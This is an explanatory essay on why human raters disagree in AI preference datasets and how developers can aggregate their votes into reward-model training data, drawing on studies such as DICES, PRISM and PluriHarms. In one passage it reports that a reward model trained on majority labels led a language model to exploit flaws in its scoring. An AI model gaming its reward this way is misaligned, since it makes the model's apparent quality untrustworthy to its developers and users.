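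Separating the rater-by-pair term from slips requires raters to judge the same pair more than once. A less demanding option is to collect several pairs on each issue and estimate each rater's leaning on that issue. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted terms for raters, conversations and demographic groups, but not for combinations of rater and conversation. If a rater is strict about racism and relaxed about medical advice, a model like theirs captures only the rater's average strictness.

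### An example with two camps

In a hypothetical dataset, eight raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Seventy pairs respond to everyday requests, and on these each rater picks the more popular response 90 percent of the time. The other 30 pairs are about white lies. Four raters choose the honest response on 90 percent of those, and the other four choose it on 10 percent.

| | Everyday requests | White lies | All pairs |
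|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters from the same camp | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Two raters from different camps | 82% | 18% | 63% |
| Average over all raters | 82% | 45% | 71% |

The overall agreement rate of 71 percent is close to InstructGPT's and doesn't reveal that the raters fall into two camps. The developer can detect the camps by learning each rater's leaning from 15 of the white-lie pairs and using it to predict that rater's choices on the other 15. These predictions are right about 90 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for predictions based on the average rater. On everyday requests, knowing who the rater is doesn't improve the predictions.

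To check that this isn't luck, the developer can shuffle the raters' names within each pair. This keeps the votes on each pair the same but removes any steady leaning, so a rater's earlier choices predict the later ones only about half the time. The gap between 90 percent and this shuffled result is evidence that raters differ in a lasting way.

A second shuffle tests whether a recorded group explains the camps. Suppose four raters live in cities and four in the country, and the camps divide exactly along that line. There are 70 ways to assign the four city labels among the eight raters, and only two separate the camps completely, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If each camp instead has three people from one place and one from the other, 34 of the 70 arrangements (49 percent) fit at least as well. The test would then find no effect of location, even though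 the camps are just as real. With only six raters, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses this second kind of shuffle. It reassigns whole demographic profiles at random and keeps each person's judgments together, because one person's 350 judgments are not independent evidence about that person's group. It also corrects for the number of groups tested, since with many comparisons some will look significant by chance.

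### Safety judgments

Google's DICES data come close to the design in the example. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *DICES Dataset* that 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. If a rater answered yes to any of the detailed safety questions, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater. The raters judged single replies rather than making preference comparisons.

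In one conversation the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 36 percent of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. They picked this conversation as an illustration, and it is probably one of the clearest cases in the data of disagreement following identity.

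Even here, most of the variation is within the racial groups. If we count "unsure" as not unsafe, two White raters would agree 52 percent of the time, two Black raters 56 percent, and a White and a Black rater 45 percent. Race accounts for about 11 percent of the variance among these 48 people. A 34-point gap matters a great deal when deciding how a chatbot should respond, but it is a poor guide to what a particular rater thinks.

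The group effects are much smaller across all 350 conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared how much each group's members agreed with one another and with everyone else, using Krippendorff's alpha and a version of it for two groups.

| Group in DICES | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 |
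| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

An alpha of 0.215 means that Latine raters disagreed with each other 78.5 percent as often as chance would predict. They disagreed with everyone else 81.1 percent as often as chance would predict, so disagreement was only about 3 percent lower within the group. For White men, it was about 5 percent lower. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. The few Asian women who took part agreed with other people more than with one another, so they did not have a shared view of chatbot safety.

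White men agreed with each other partly because they answered "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". That could reflect a view about which conversations do harm, or just leniency. Leniency would matter less if raters were choosing between two replies.

Homan and colleagues combined these data with ratings of 990 more conversations, for a total of 252 raters in the United States and India. They found no clear effect of race or gender separately, but some large effects of the two together. For instance, they estimate that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. They also report a strong effect of age, though the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

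Their model's group terms account for 27 to 30 percent of the variation in ratings, but much of that may reflect differences in the conversations rather than the raters' demographics. Every version of the model with demographics also included either the phase of data collection or an expert's rating of how harmful the conversation was, and the third phase used different conversations, more of them unsafe.

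*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, allows a cleaner estimate. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent with interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Differences between prompts aren't disagreement, so it is fairer to exclude them, which raises the share for traits to at least 3 percent, or 9 percent with interactions.

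Even these figures may overstate how much raters' traits explain. The larger model used 24 predictors for only 100 people, so it could fit some individuals' quirks by chance. It also had no term for the individual rater, which makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a person's earlier ratings predict later ones. They gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict the same rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it was given everyone's average scores instead. So raters have consistent tendencies that an average hides. Some of the improvement could come from learning that one person gives high scores to everything, which isn't necessarily a difference in values. The researchers also split the prompts at random rather than by issue,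 so the test doesn't show whether someone who is strict about privacy on one prompt is strict about it on another.

### Political prompts and everyday requests

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them to hold some conversations on any subject, some about their values, and some about a controversy. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good.

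In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Their survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring particular responses, so raters' stated principles may be a poor guide to their choices.

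Participants wrote their own prompts, so groups' ratings may differ because the groups discussed different topics. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion predicted people's topics. About 11 percent of the effects were statistically significant, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people, for example, discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did.

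Participants' ratings also differed when they asked the models nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. But each person saw replies from at most four of the 21 models, so they were generally not rating the same text.

The models' rankings varied by region. One Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants, so regional changes are hard to interpret without comparing them with the changes in random groups of the same size. Some models' ranks also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversies and poorly on unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Political prompts therefore need a separate analysis, but these differences in rank don't show that people disagreed more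 about them.

In 2025, 530 of the participants returned for a more direct test. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the original ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everyone's choices, and the other also learned something specific to each person. In blind comparisons, participants judged these two against a version without this training and one that had a description of the user in its instructions.

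| Model | Chosen first after the opening reply |
|---|---|
| Trained, with a component for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everybody's choices | 28.5% |
| Not trained on PRISM | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personal version only 1.46 points above the pooled one. The trained models' advantage also did not vary detectably between everyday conversations and those about values or controversies. If clashing values had shaped most of the original choices, we would expect personal training to have helped more.

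The small gain could also reflect weak data and methods. Each person had held only about six conversations two years earlier, with replies limited to around 50 words. Their broad views hadn't changed much, since 92 percent still endorsed what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. But many of them wanted similar things, and they rarely specified in their statements which of two replies about abortion they would prefer.

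OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) suggests where value differences are most likely. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to prompts where good behaviour might be a matter of opinion. OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

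Like Anthropic's 63 percent, this figure measures people's agreement with an outside judge, not with each other. A gap on political content could mean that participants disagreed among themselves, or that they shared a view that differed from the Model Spec or from GPT-5's reading of it. OpenAI leaves disagreement among participants to future research.

Everyday prompts can also reveal value differences if the responses express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time. A believer and an atheist could easily choose differently, but only if they see both responses.

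Ordinary sampling seldom produces responses that express different values. Researchers, mostly from Meta, drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models and found that only 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they told a model to write four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. Low disagreement on everyday requests may therefore mean that raters share the same values, or that the responses they compared didn't differ in values.

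For their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues wrote and selected responses that did differ in this way. They showed these responses to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples chosen to represent each country. They scored each person's choices on two scales from 0 to 1, one running from consistently traditional to consistently secular and the other from security to self-expression. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction. A developer who knew a rater's nationality would therefore learn little about which response they would choose.

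Random choices would produce much of the spread, so it is weaker evidence of strong differences between individuals than it looks. Each person saw 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven concerned any one scale. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses to seven prompts would land at least 0.2 from the middle a quarter of the time. To separate values from chance, one could score each person on half of their prompts and see how well that score predicts their choices on the other half.

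### Identity, individual leanings and noise

Some researchers think disagreement mainly reflects who the raters are, and the lynching example shows why. A reply can seem harmless to some people but threatening to those whose families have been affected by its subject. Averaging over hundreds of conversations hides this because most of them don't concern any particular group. Chua and colleagues cite a survey of young Malaysians in which 73 percent of Malays supported continued privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups, while 65 percent of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. On a prompt about that policy, group membership could matter far more than the 2 or 3 percent typical of a broad dataset.

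Others argue that group effects are small and that most of the variation is individual or unstable. The averages in DICES and PluriHarms support this view, as does the small benefit of personalized training in PRISM-X. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement in less social tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. For offensive language, they cite evidence that people's moral values matter more than where they come from. They warn against assuming that an individual shares the typical view of their group.

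For an ordinary preference dataset, the second view fits the evidence better. A developer who recorded only age, gender and country would probably explain a few percent of the disagreement and might wrongly conclude that the rest was noise. Small group effects aren't evidence against value differences, since two neighbours of the same age and religion can disagree completely about white lies. A better test is whether each person chooses consistently across pairs on the same issue. The published results for these datasets don't establish how often people do.

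For safety and political prompts, the developer should compare rater groups on each issue separately and report the size of each gap with its margin of error. Both figures are needed because a gap can be statistically significant across thousands of judgments but too small to matter, and a large gap can be based on very few people. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in all.

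### What a narrow pool of raters hides

A small pool of raters may not include the people who would disagree. If one person in ten holds a certain view, a random team of five has a 59 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. A team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, would almost certainly include at least one such person, but perhaps only four, which is too few to tell whether their ratings reflect a shared view or separate habits.

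More judgments from the same people don't solve this. Suppose the share of pairs in which a rater prefers the honest response has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across raters. With 20 raters in each of two groups, the gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if every rater judges thousands of pairs.

Screening raters can make the pool look more united than the public is. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT's raters, for example, favoured people who shared the researchers' views as well as people who were careful. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement as one sign of an unreliable rater, but inspected each case before removing anyone. Developers can reduce the risk by screening raters on factual questions and keeping disputed moral questions out of the test.

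Most public preference data can't be used to test whether disagreement follows raters' values. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that the major public datasets have either one rater per item or a single label that merges several people's judgments. They also cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022.

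With one anonymous label per pair, nobody can tell whether the rater who chose the honest response to the birthday note also chose the honest response about the haircut. Giving each rater a consistent ID would allow a partial test, even with one judgment per pair, if the developer assigned pairs at random. When raters choose their own subjects, as they did in PRISM and in Anthropic's data, it is hard to separate a rater's leanings from the effect of the prompts they wrote.

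Even several judgments per pair aren't enough for this test if the judges change each time. Chua and colleagues recruited participants from Malaysia's main ethnic groups but randomly assigned three judges to each prompt, so they could not compare the groups on any one question. Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, is better suited. It has 233,319 comparisons, including 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, and many of its raters took part in several conversations. Raters explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words, so a researcher who finds two camps can read what each camp thought it was choosing.

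## Choosing what to do with the remaining disagreement

A developer who has worked out why raters disagree still has to turn their votes into training data. The six usual ways to do this suit different kinds of disagreement, and they differ in who decides which response is better when the guidelines don't settle it.

| Option | When it fits | Main cost | Who decides the open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
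| Correct errors | Raters missed a fact or misapplied a rule | Skilled checking of individual pairs | Nobody, if the checkers change only errors |
| Tighten the guidelines | Raters read a rule differently, or no rule covers the case | Writing, testing and relabelling | The developer |
| Take the majority vote | Raters make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer | Several votes per pair, and the loss of minority views | Whichever raters happen to outnumber the others |
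| Drop disputed pairs | Raters have no real preference | Less data, especially on hard choices | The reward model, by extrapolating from other pairs |
| Train on every vote | Raters hold settled views, but one model has to serve everyone | Several votes per pair, with mistakes counted as views | Mostly the majority, once training is over |
| Model a spread of rewards | Raters hold settled views, and the developer can make use of the differences | Several votes per pair and a more complex model | The developer, by choosing how to use the spread |

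### Correcting errors and tightening the guidelines

If a rater missed an invented statistic, the developer should correct the label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much such checking helps. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways.

| What the checkers had | Average score afterwards |
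|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Notes on each pair as well, including criteria that a language model wrote for it | 72.1 |
| The notes, a detailed protocol, and tools such as search engines | 74.2 |

Each method used different pairs. Before this test, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to explain this way. To find errors, people seem to need tools and clear criteria as well as a second look.

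Liu and colleagues also reused some of the pairs they had discarded, swapping the labels where their checks indicated that the rejected response was better. Training on these pairs raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, but AI had labelled most of this data, and the benchmarks include a lot of maths, code and factual questions. Swapping labels on questions of taste would only replace one preference with another.

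OpenAI had less success in its summarization project, where the researchers removed doubtful labels instead of checking them. Raters recorded their confidence in each choice, and the researchers set a confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80 percent of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful than the others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Removing the raters with the poorest agreement had not helped either. Low confidence is a reason to check a label, but hesitant choices can still be right more than half the time.

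Tighter guidelines suit cases where the developer knows which response it wants but hasn't said so. The developer then has to relabel or remove the comparisons made under the old guidelines, or the reward model will learn from both sets of rules.

### Taking the majority vote

Suppose ten raters judge the two responses to the user who hated a friend's birthday present. Six choose the note that says the user loved it, and four choose the honest one. A developer who takes the majority vote records the same label as if all ten had chosen the white lie.

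Let d be the reward model's score for the white lie minus its score for the honest note. The loss on this pair is −log σ(d), which doesn't account for the four people who objected. It is 0.51 when d is 0.41, 0.13 when d is 2, and 0.02 when d is 4. Because the loss keeps falling as d grows, training keeps pushing the scores apart, limited only by how long it runs and by its updates on other pairs.

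This is reasonable if the four made a mistake. If they hold a settled view, the result also depends on who happened to judge the pair. When the whole pool of raters divides 60–40, a single rater picks the minority's response 40 percent of the time, the majority of three raters picks it 35 percent, and the majority of five picks it 32 percent. The developer would need about 65 raters to bring this down to 5 percent.

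### Dropping disputed pairs

Dropping a pair that raters disagree on keeps both preferences out of the training data, but the language model still has to answer similar prompts. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested the effect of selecting pairs by agreement in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's summarization data, choosing the pairs with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced range of agreement, or at random.

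The model trained on data with a range of rater agreement predicted new choices best, and the one trained on the data with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also used the rank correlation tau to compare the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
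| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A developer who kept only high-agreement pairs would get a model that is good at spotting factual errors but worse at judging whether a summary is well organised and includes what matters. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial signs of quality from easy pairs. The random set was similar to the balanced one, so a developer may not need to select pairs. The results may not apply to pairs that raise a moral question, because the study covers only summaries and many of its low-agreement pairs may be near-ties. In one, raters split 11–11 between two similar descriptions of a dilemma about a road trip.

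Dropping disputed prompts makes more sense when testing a model. Zhang and colleagues, who had sorted the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause, also tried an AI judge on MultiPref. It named a winner on 73.8 percent of disputed pairs and 73.1 percent of agreed ones. They then looked at the 50 prompts in WildBench, a public test of chat models, that seemed most likely to divide people. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the test's AI judge preferred compliance every time. A developer whose model refused such requests as a matter of policy would lose points. Leaving these prompts out narrows what the test measures, but it also stops the test from penalizing those refusals.

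### Training on every vote

If the developer trains on all ten votes about the birthday present, the loss becomes

loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6, so d is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A larger d now increases the loss, so training pushes the reward model to learn that people are divided.

The next stage of training can undo this. If the language model could give only these two responses and started out equally likely to give either, the odds that it writes the white lie after training would be e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

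| β | Chance of the white lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent |
| 0.5 | 69 percent |
| 0.1 | 98 percent |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9 percent |

OpenAI used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 for its main summarization models. Real training stops before it reaches these limits, but it still moves the model toward them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split, where a model trained without any penalty always gives the response that 51 percent prefer. The paper proposes a different penalty, under which the model would give each response about as often as people prefer it.

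Matching the votes this way isn't always desirable. If the four raters had missed an error, the model would give the worse response 40 percent of the time. If they objected to lying, whether a user got an honest note would depend on luck.

Even so, training on every vote can have practical advantages. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or the share of votes for each response. The model trained on vote shares was more accurate on a test of human preferences (59.3 percent against 57.1) but less accurate on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning (71.7 against 75.9).

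The reward model trained on majority labels was also badly overconfident on the human preferences. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice, was 0.295 (lower is better). Always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25, and the model trained on vote shares scored 0.236. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, the majority-label model soon led it to exploit flaws in the scoring. They measured this with another reward model, not with people.

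On HelpSteer3, training on vote shares gave slightly better accuracy on both tests, so majority labels don't always have the advantage on RewardBench.

### What reward models predict on disputed pairs

A reward model also has to predict how people will divide over pairs that were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training ordinary reward models on majority labels and on all votes, then measuring how strongly each model favoured one response. In the table, 0.5 means the model favours neither response and 1 means it favours one completely.

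| Pairs in the test | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly marked as ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Disputed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Disputed, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models preferred one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, whichever labels they were trained on. On HelpSteer2, their preferences were slightly weaker on disputed pairs. All the models had weaker preferences on ties, so they can detect when two responses are about equally good, but they are poor at detecting when responses differ in ways that people value differently.

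Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models decisively favour one response even when raters disagree. This describes the models trained on majority labels fairly well, but training on all votes seems to cause a different problem. In a disputed MultiPref pair, the more popular response has between half and three quarters of the votes that favour either response, so a prediction of 0.663 is reasonable. On agreed pairs, nobody chose the other response, so 0.669 looks much too low. Training on all votes made the predictions less confident on both kinds of pair, but did not teach the models to distinguish them.

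### Modelling a spread of rewards

To capture disagreement between raters, a distributional reward model predicts the average reward for each response and how widely people's rewards vary around it, rather than a single score. Raters are likely to disagree about a pair of responses if the averages are close and the spreads are wide.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such models detect disputes. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a random disputed pair as more likely to divide people than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small difference in scores as the sign of a dispute.

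| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model for each dataset improved on the ordinary models by about 0.16. The model with an average and a spread also predicted raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary ones did. But an AUROC of 0.615 means the model gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. A developer could use it to decide which pairs need more raters, but would still need to ask those raters.

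There is also a mathematical problem, which Fang and colleagues set out. If r is a response's average reward and s its spread, these models predict that the first response wins with probability

P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability, much as σ does. A 60–40 split requires the fraction to be about 0.25. Averages that differ by 0.36 with spreads of 1 will produce it, and so will averages that differ by 0.72 with spreads of 2. Since doubling everything leaves every prediction unchanged, votes alone can't fix the size of the spread.

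Fang and colleagues solve this by adding judgments of single responses as bad, normal or good. Suppose people rate one response bad 16 percent of the time, normal 68 percent and good 16 percent, and rate another bad 31 percent of the time, normal 38 percent and good 31 percent. Both have the same average reward, but the second has twice the spread. With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose to between 78 and 82 percent.

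However, the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. On the test of human preferences, one version scored 58.2 percent, while the ordinary model trained on vote shares scored 59.3 percent. The estimated spread may also reflect variation in the AI judge's scores more than disagreement between people.

Once a model estimates how widely rewards for a reply are spread across people, the developer has to decide how to use that spread. Fang and colleagues got better results by penalising replies with a wide spread. Suppose a blunt reply has an average reward of 1 and a spread of 2, and a bland one has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The blunt reply ranks higher by average, but the bland one ranks higher by the 10th percentile, the reward that only a tenth of people would fall below (−0.14 against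 −1.56). Ranking by the 10th percentile protects people from replies they would strongly dislike, but it can also take away replies that others would love.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using several reward models, so that the share of models scoring a reply higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. For the birthday present, three of five equally weighted models might score the white lie higher, and two the honest note. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model, and can then show users several replies, combine them into one, let users choose a model, or pick one at random. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of reward models can match the votes closely on average.

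The method works without records of which rater cast which vote, so it can't recover any rater's actual views. If 60 percent of raters favour the white lie about the birthday present and 60 percent favour one about a friend's haircut, the share who favour both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The method might therefore produce a model with a combination of opinions that no rater holds. Training several language models also costs more than training one.

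### Reducing disagreement or preserving it

The choice between these options depends partly on what one thinks disagreement is. The oldest view is that it is error. Xu, Santosh and Plank trace this view to early language tasks, such as labelling names in a text, where developers assumed that each item had one right answer. The view still fits many preference comparisons. For example, if four raters in ten liked a response that invents a statistic, that is no reason to preserve their votes.

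Others see disagreement as information about the people who will use the model. Kraus and Kroll argue that how much of it to keep depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer. Deciding what an unclear image shows allows some reasonable disagreement, even with good instructions. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on people's own beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to differ and want the developer to record how. They don't think every vote on a subjective question should be kept, though, because tired and careless people answer those questions too.

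One preference comparison can involve all three kinds of judgment. A rater choosing between two replies about vaccines may have to check a figure, work out what the user meant, and decide how far to respect a parent's wishes. The developer can correct the figure without settling the moral question.

Xu, Santosh and Plank go further and argue that disagreement is worth keeping as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it expresses the variety of human values, which a model used by so many people should preserve. They would keep it, and accept the added cost, even if it didn't improve the model's predictions or its users' satisfaction. Someone who values disagreement only as information would discard it in that case.

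Their argument is much stronger for moral disagreements than for disputes about bullet points. They recognise that sometimes there has to be a single decision, and suggest following courts, which issue one ruling but publish the dissenting judges' opinions. A developer can similarly train on the majority's choice while keeping every vote and the reasons for it. This takes little extra work once the votes exist, and allows the developer to reconsider later. But keeping the dissent in the dataset doesn't make the model more pluralistic, because a user who receives the white lie will never see it.

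### Whether raters are instruments or voters

Low agreement is a defect only if raters are supposed to agree. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles raters might have. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the model behaves.

| Role | Whom to hire | What disagreement means | How to combine votes |
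|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who will choose as the developer would | Someone misjudged what the developer wants | Majority, which the developer may overrule |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is probably wrong | Majority can be reasonable |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | The public is divided | Keep the proportions |
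| Exercise authority | A representative sample | People want different things | Whatever procedure is fair |

If raters are meant to apply the developer's policy, the developer has to decide what it wants for any pair of responses the guidelines leave open, and then tell the raters. If the guidelines don't cover white lies, for example, the developer can't learn its own policy by counting how many raters guessed each way.

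If raters' own views are meant to count, each label on the same pair is a vote, and it matters who takes part. Coyne argues that being hired does not by itself give a lone rater authority. A random or representative group might have some authority if the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. Majority rule is then a natural starting point, especially when the same people vote on many questions, so that those who lose one vote can win another.

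The InstructGPT raters don't fit either role well. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes sense if they are meant to extend the developer's judgment. But the guidelines left hard cases to individual raters, so one contractor's opinion on a question such as white lies could become the training label without OpenAI choosing that answer or the public having a say.

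Asking all 40 or so raters would not have made this a fair vote. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, a result of 24 to 16 would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so most of the public could still have disagreed with the majority of raters. In fact, most of the raters were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. For the birthday note, an editor could apply the developer's rules on length and tone. To decide whether an assistant should help people tell white lies, however, the developer could either answer the question openly in the guidelines or put it to a much larger and more representative group and agree beforehand to accept the result.
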